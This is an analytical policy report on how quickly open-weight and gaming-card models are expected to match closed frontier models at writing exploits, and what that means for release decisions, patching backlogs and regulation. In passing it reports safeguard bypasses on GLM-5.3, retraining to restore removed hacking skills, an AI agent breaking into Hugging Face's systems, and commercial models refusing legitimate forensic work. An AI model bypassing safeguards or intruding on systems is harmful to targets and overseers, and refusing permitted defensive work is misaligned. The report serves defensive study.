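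Pateder calls the forecast conservative because it assumes laptops will not improve. However, the forecast date is only for matching benchmark scores, with equal performance on real work expected 6 to 12 months later. If the same delay applied to exploit-writing, a benchmark match in July 2027 would mean equal usefulness to attackers in the first half of 2028. The delay may be shorter for ExploitBench, which already requires working exploits for real flaws.

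In the more recent *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the programmer jyn expects a GLM model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September 2027. Astra scores 100 percent on ExploitBench, so the test can no longer be used to tell whether closed models are pulling further ahead.

| Forecast | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Many companies at Mythos level in 6 to 12 months | At least one in the same month, another close in 5 |
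| Interconnects, April | Open reproduction after 6 to 18 months | Nearly matched on ExploitBench at about the fast end |
| Citizen Hacker, April | 85% chance of open-weight parity on three tests by the end of 2026 | CyberGym threshold passed in August |
| solresol, July | Open weights in April to August 2027; gaming cards in 2028 or 2029 | First date 7 to 12 months too late; second still open |
| jyn, September | A GLM model at Astra's level by September 2027 | Still open |
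| Pateder | Mythos-level models on ordinary laptops by 2029 | Still open |

When these forecasts have been wrong about open weights, they have mostly predicted progress later than it happened. This is a reason to take the earlier half of the range for gaming cards seriously, but not to make the whole forecast earlier, because catching up with a model that runs on servers is a different problem from fitting its skills into 24 or 32 GB. In July, AISI also warned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Open-weight models came close on ExploitBench within two months, but no such result exists yet for small models.

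### What could lengthen the lag

Laboratories could stop publishing the weights of their strongest models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a fictional Chinese model at this level being released openly as usual, released first to companies, or kept completely secret. The real GLM-5.3 combined the first two outcomes, since *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that only trusted partners could use it before the open release.

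Withholding weights would affect future capabilities more than this one, because GLM-5.3 is already available as a teacher for smaller models. A company can also keep its large models closed and still publish small ones, as Alibaba did when it kept Qwen3.7-Plus closed but released Qwen3.8-27B. The best indicators are whether the highest-scoring Chinese model on cyber tests can still be downloaded and how many weeks pass between its launch and the release of its weights.

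Better protection against distillation would also lengthen mainly the first part of the lag. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese laboratories back, and that they stay close partly by copying US models on a large scale. If so, Anthropic's new defences should lengthen the lag for the first Chinese models trained entirely after October, unless their developers switched to copying another US company's models.

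Some skills, such as writing exploits that depend on obscure details of a program, may need more parameters than fit on a gaming graphics card. Tunguz, an investor who uses Qwen3.8-27B in his own agent, says small models must reason out answers that larger ones remember. Tests of different-sized models from the same family would show how much size matters. If GLM-5.3-Flash scored far below GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench despite similar training, a much smaller model would probably take longer to gain these skills than the main forecast assumes.

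Memory could be a constraint too. The most expensive MacBook Pro has been limited to 128 GB of memory since late 2023, according to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. That memory has become about 50 percent faster since then. Higher memory prices would not change when a model first fits an existing computer, but fewer people would own such a computer, and manufacturers would have less reason to add memory. The memory and price of the top gaming card are therefore worth tracking.

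### What could shorten the lag

Consumer hardware with more memory could run larger models. Under the densing law, doubling a gaming card's memory from 32 to 64 GB would bring a given capability to it about 3.3 months sooner. Epoch AI expects that keeping part of a model in ordinary memory or compressing it more strongly would shorten the general lag modestly but reduce speed or quality.

Better post-training could save much more time. GLM-5.3 and MopMonk both made large gains in exploit-writing without a new base model. *To the Frontier and Back Again* (McIntosh, 2026) reports that open-weight models could also find a previously unknown Windows flaw that closed models had found in as little as 76 minutes. A GLM model succeeded without help, most of the others needed a hint, and most produced a working demonstration. The models ran locally but were not limited to a gaming card's memory, so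 the test does not show that the skill has reached consumer hardware. The clearest warning that it will soon do so would be a security-trained model with about 30 billion parameters that solved more than 150 ExploitGym tasks.

AI systems could also speed up the research, for example by designing practice tasks and testing training methods. The Decoder reports that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. This acceleration is consistent with faster research, but it does not show how much of the work AI did. The acceleration would also shorten the consumer lag only if small models benefited. Measuring the time between a large open-weight model and the first gaming-card model to match it on the same cyber test would show this directly. If that time fell below four months for exploit-writing, the main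 forecast for new capabilities would be too slow.

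## What the lags imply for releasing models

Each developer decides who gets a new model first and whether to publish its weights, but none can control how quickly others catch up. A closed developer that holds a model back can expect open-weight models to match its cyber skills after about four to seven months, and models that run on a gaming card to match them perhaps ten months after that. This delay protects people only if they use it to fix software, and so far they have fixed flaws far more slowly than AI has found them.

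### What Project Glasswing achieved in five months

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because, by its own account, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access in the meantime. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, six weeks after the launch. The programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. GLM-5.3 arrived in late August, so the first partners had just under five months before attackers could download a similar model, and those who joined later had less time.

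There is no public count of how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly repair their own software, and these repairs do not appear in Anthropic's totals. Mozilla is an exception. It fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

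Open-source software has better records. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
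| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Most of the possible flaws are unverified. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94 percent to be real. That 94 percent includes some flaws that others had already reported and some that maintainers do not plan to fix. These totals are separate from the partners' 10,000 flaws, so the low share of patches does not measure how well the partners have done.

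The count closest to GLM-5.3's release comes from VulnCheck, a critic that sells data on software flaws. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's records marked 202 flaws as fixed on 8 September and only 217 on 2 November, although Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings in between. Cornelißen shows that this count is too low, because the total of 629 includes every fix that maintainers have published, even when they didn't reply to the report. Between about 200 and 629 of the reported open-source flaws therefore had a fix when GLM-5.3 became available.

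In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details of the flaws it finds and asks people to trust it. Publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic instead publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once the details are public, outsiders can check them against the fingerprint, but until then they can't judge how serious most of the flaws are.

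### Comparing the lag with patching times

From 22 May to 2 November, the number of patched open-source flaws rose by 532, or just over three a day. At that pace, an extra month before GLM-5.3's release would have allowed about 100 more fixes, and patching the other 4,458 reported flaws would take nearly four years. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong or concern flaws that nobody intends to fix, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers publish without an announcement. Even so, an extra month or two of lag would not clear it.

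Before a flaw is patched, someone has to verify it and write a report, which can take longer than writing the patch. Anthropic calls this human review the step that limits its pace, and several maintainers have also asked the company to send reports more slowly. In May, Anthropic gave two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw, although an average calculated so early probably leaves out the flaws that take longest.

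Companies can patch their own code faster than open-source projects can. Users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch, or about 100 a day, with a model that was already on general sale. Those flaws may have been less serious, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to open-source projects usually depending on volunteers for fixes.

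Poor reports waste the volunteers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. In one analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Cornelißen's own project checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 reports, though it covers only 15 software projects.

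Disclosure rules also affect how much of the lag defenders can use. By convention, the finder of a flaw keeps it secret for up to 90 days while the maintainer works on a fix. Any flaw that Anthropic reported after about the end of May was still within this period when GLM-5.3 came out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to shorten the period to 30 days for serious flaws in January 2027. The shorter period fits a lag of a few months better, but if maintainers miss the deadline, their unpatched flaws will become public sooner.

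### A model of who is delayed

Time also helps defenders only if attackers actually have to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* presents a mathematical model of this problem. It follows three groups: sophisticated attackers, who can look for another way to get a similar model; opportunistic attackers, who mostly use what is easy to get; and defenders spread across many organisations. It compares four policies:

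- The developer keeps control of access permanently.
- Selected defenders get early access, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- The developer publishes the weights immediately, with safeguards.
- The developer publishes the weights immediately, with few restrictions.

If the developer restricts the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time. The chance of having one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the group's rate per year and the average wait is 1/λ years. If a model has usefulness q to a group, publishing it immediately increases the capability the group can expect to have at time t by

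q · e^(−λt)

The paper's baseline rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, immediate publication would add 39 percent of the model's usefulness for sophisticated attackers and 50 percent for defenders, because more of the attackers than the defenders would have found a substitute anyway. For opportunistic attackers with no other route, publication would add almost all of the model's usefulness. Restricting a model can therefore hold defenders back more than the most capable attackers and still prevent a lot of harm.

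Social welfare in the model is the total benefit of access over time, minus the total harm from attacks and a one-time penalty for irreversible decisions. At the baseline values, welfare is highest when defenders get early access before publication, and slightly lower under immediate publication with safeguards. Permanent control ranks third, and publication with few restrictions ranks last.

This ranking is fragile because the author chose the inputs for illustration. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, immediate publication with safeguards ranks first in 44 percent, early access in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent and publication with few restrictions in 7 percent. Permanent control ranks first in 8 percent of combinations when the inputs can vary only a little and 32 percent when they can vary a lot. These percentages don't measure how likely a policy is to be right.

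The model is more useful for showing what early access depends on. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders turn access into working protection, and τ the length of the early-access period. The chance that a defender is protected before publication, and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute, is

μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate. The table applies this to Glasswing, treating GLM-5.3's release 4.7 months after the launch as the end of the period. It keeps the paper's baseline rate for attackers.

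| Average time to working protection | After 4.7 months | If the period were twice as long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 27% | 40% |
| 4.8 months (the paper's baseline) | 54% | 68% |
| 2.4 months | 76% | 83% |

Doubling the period raises the chance from the baseline of 54 percent to 68 percent, while protecting systems twice as fast instead raises it to 76 percent. Faster protection helps more because it also gets defenders ahead of attackers who find a substitute early.

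### Why a benchmark lag is not the delay

The measured lag of four to seven months is the time until the first public model matches a closed one, not the average time attackers wait. Some attackers get access to a closed model much sooner through a stolen account, as the OALABS attacker did. Others wait longer because they cannot run the matching open-weight model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked data-centre processors for Kimi K3, which is beyond the reach of most small criminals and small defenders.

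A single lag also cannot show which side waits longer. If a calculation used the same average wait of five months for both sides, restriction would appear to give neither an advantage, but only because the calculation assumed equal waits.

Anyone who can rent a server can use a matching open-weight model as an adequate substitute, so the lag before one appears is a rough upper limit on their wait. For someone limited to a gaming card, the upper limit is the consumer lag. The mathematical model represents these limits poorly because it assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute and that the groups find theirs independently, whereas GLM-5.3 became available to everyone on the same day.

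A better estimate would need data on how long attackers take to get a substitute by any route, and how long defenders take to install protection after getting access. Neither figure exists. Anthropic's patch counts provide some data on defenders, but they count fixes when maintainers publish them, not when users install them.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Open-weight developers have tried shorter delays. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks, and KrASIA reports that the company wanted the time for security checks and stronger safeguards. Selected partners had access during that period. By contrast, organisations still have to register to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's most cyber-capable models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes.

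Two weeks is too short for much patching. It is about as long as Anthropic's average for writing one serious patch, which leaves no time for users to install it. At the welfare model's baseline values, a defender would have a 9 percent chance of being protected within two weeks.

The delay was also close to Moonshot's normal practice. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model and Kimi K3.1 Pro's after 12 days, though the public could use both models as services in the meantime. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later, in an early experiment with gradual release.

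The extra safety work does not seem to have achieved much. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this result, but CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which never refused to continue on CAISI's exploit-writing tasks.

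Safeguards that experts can remove may still be worth having. Under the welfare model's baseline assumptions, they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the AI model's value to defenders by 13 percent. At those values, they clearly improve the outcome. GLM-5.3's safeguards probably deter a smaller share, because bypassing them takes little skill. The most certain benefit of the delay was two weeks' warning that such a model was coming.

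### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable at hacking by removing security-related data from two stages of its training, while keeping the general programming tasks. Maier describes the company's internal test, in which a model has three attempts to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained on all the data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the published version solved 81 percent. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

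The removal therefore cancelled 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the new training would have added, or about a sixth. But percentage points understate changes near the top of a test, and the model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. On an odds-based scale like CAISI's, the full training added about 510 points and the removal took away about 140, more than a quarter.

The removal made less difference to attackers as a whole. On the same test, Moonshot reports a score of 85.7 percent for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model. Publishing the more capable Kimi would have raised the best open-weight score by at most 5 points.

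Moonshot was aiming for that small difference. It says that open weights should not extend the limits of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This amounts to a release rule based on a minimum lag. Other developers could adopt such a rule, but it would need an independent test, because nobody outside Moonshot can check the company's scores. Three months is also short compared with the patching times above. And closed models on public sale have filters, so attackers may not yet have access to their full capabilities.

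Further training could probably restore much of what Moonshot removed, although nobody seems to have published an attempt. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that people with a model's weights can add harmful capabilities as well as remove safeguards. Post-training alone made GLM-5.3 far better at writing exploits than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro should be an easier case because it kept its programming skill and most of its exploit-writing ability. The main obstacle is its size, since training a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters takes a large, expensive server cluster.

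This obstacle could leave small defenders worse off than wealthy attackers. Defenders also need to write exploits, for example to test whether a flaw is dangerous or a patch works. Moonshot argues that open models help teams check old code that rarely gets a security review. Those teams will mostly use the model as published, while a state agency could afford to retrain it.

### Testing what a model can become

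Other people can modify a published model without the original developer's permission, so a developer that tests only the version it plans to publish will underestimate what people can do with the model later. For example, MopMonk's developers made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash much better at writing exploits, and NariQ halved the memory that Qwen3.8-27B needs.

OpenAI set a partial precedent with its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before publishing them, it trained them for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, and tested the result. It published the models despite concluding, according to Zhang, that the release could add new capabilities in biology, where other open-weight models already performed about as well.

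A similar review for cyber would need to cover at least five versions:

| Version to test | What the test would measure |
| --- | --- |
| The model as published, with good agent software and a large token budget | The skill available on the first day |
| Copies that specialists have trained further on security tasks, at several fixed budgets | How much skill others could add or restore, and at what cost |
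| A model of about 30 billion parameters trained on its output | Which skills could soon reach a gaming card |
| Copies compressed to 4 and 2.5 bits per parameter, on the smallest hardware that can hold them | Whether home users could run the model without losing the skill |
| The best existing open-weight models, after the same training and compression | How much the new release would add |

All five should attempt the same private tasks, including complete exploits and long network attacks, since short puzzles don't reveal the most important weaknesses. Government testers such as AISI and CAISI could run the review, so nobody has to rely on the developer's own scores. The retrained copies should stay with the testers.

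Each fixed budget has to represent a particular attacker. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One budget could represent a lone attacker with a gaming PC and a month, and another a criminal group that can rent servers for half a year. Removing the data would offer little protection if the small budget were enough to restore Kimi K3.1 Pro's lost skill, but it would still stop most people if restoring the skill took the large one.

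These tests would take longer than Z.ai's two weeks. CAISI finished evaluating GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release, and it did not have to train new versions first. Passing the tests would not prove that a model is safe. Training and compression methods will improve after the weights are published, so developers should treat each result as a minimum estimate of the model's capabilities. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests reopening the question whenever a comparable foreign model appears or the cost of running models falls sharply. Such a review can only influence the next release if the weights are already published.

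### Small models and legal thresholds

Small models could avoid close review if laws measure risk by the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

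A common estimate of training computation is

operations = 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 27 billion parameters would reach the European threshold after about 62 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 620 trillion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on roughly 36 trillion tokens, which would put a 27-billion-parameter model at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below both.

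Distillation makes the mismatch worse because the small model can learn from a teacher model that took far more compute to train, and the formula doesn't count that compute. A threshold based on the number of parameters would have the same weakness.

The European law lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it, so the law can cover small models. But being above a threshold would not stop a model from being published. Zhang finds that government rules on these risks have mostly required companies to be open about their safety work and have not prescribed technical measures.

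A threshold based on test scores would fit this problem better. Most large developers' voluntary safety policies already set such thresholds for cyber skills. For small models, the threshold could be 150 solved ExploitGym tasks, about the level at which exploit-writing by a model on a gaming graphics card would become a serious concern. Developers could start with a small sample of tasks and run the full review only if a model did well. The rule would be hard to enforce against the many people who modify published models, so it would have to apply mainly to the companies that release the originals.

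### Arguments for and against open release

An incident in July 2026 is good evidence that defenders need open models. An AI agent had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, which also kept the evidence private. OpenAI later identified the main cause of the break-in as one of its own internal research models, which was running with reduced safeguards during cyber tests, so keeping that model closed had not prevented it from doing harm.

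Supporters of open models also want to prevent the concentration of power, which Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers the clearest argument for such models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). And if several laboratories are about to publish similar weights, a developer that withholds its own deprives its users of some benefit and hardly slows attackers.

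That last argument is good for a model that matches what people can already download, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but weak for the first model at a new level. GLM-5.3 gave opportunistic attackers a skill they could not have downloaded the day before. If every laboratory justifies its release by saying the others would do the same, the first release comes sooner than any of them would choose. Defenders also do not always need a model to be published. Hugging Face recommends that they keep a vetted model on their own servers for emergencies, and a closed developer could license one privately or give identified responders a mode with fewer refusals.

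The case for withholding a model's weights is that a developer can still publish them later but can never take them back. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic's restraint also held back a capability that no one else was selling. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, completed far fewer exploits than Anthropic's model in the first ExploitBench results.

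However, the protection lasts only until another developer publishes a similar model, and it favours those with early access. Glasswing reached about 200 organisations after its expansion, a tiny share of those that attackers might target. A developer's motives can also distort the decision, because restricting a model protects the income from selling access to it, while publishing one can win users and leave others to bear the harm from misuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for caution and Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants more open US models, and both have large commercial interests in the outcome.

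A third view is that better defence matters more than either choice. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Claude Mythos 5 on their own computer, because keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". The short lag supports this view, as does the NCSC's finding that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026. Faster updates and multi-factor login help whichever laboratory releases the next model.

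Delay still has some value, though, because better defence takes time. If open-source maintainers keep patching the flaws Anthropic reported at the rate of mid-2026, they will fix about 780 more by July 2027, the median date for a model running on a gaming card to write exploits at Mythos Preview's level. That would leave roughly 3,700 of the flaws reported by November without a known fix. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks AI-found flaws and passes them to the defenders responsible, but it had not said how many fixes resulted. Paying people to verify reports and write patches would be a better use of the remaining months than finding more flaws.
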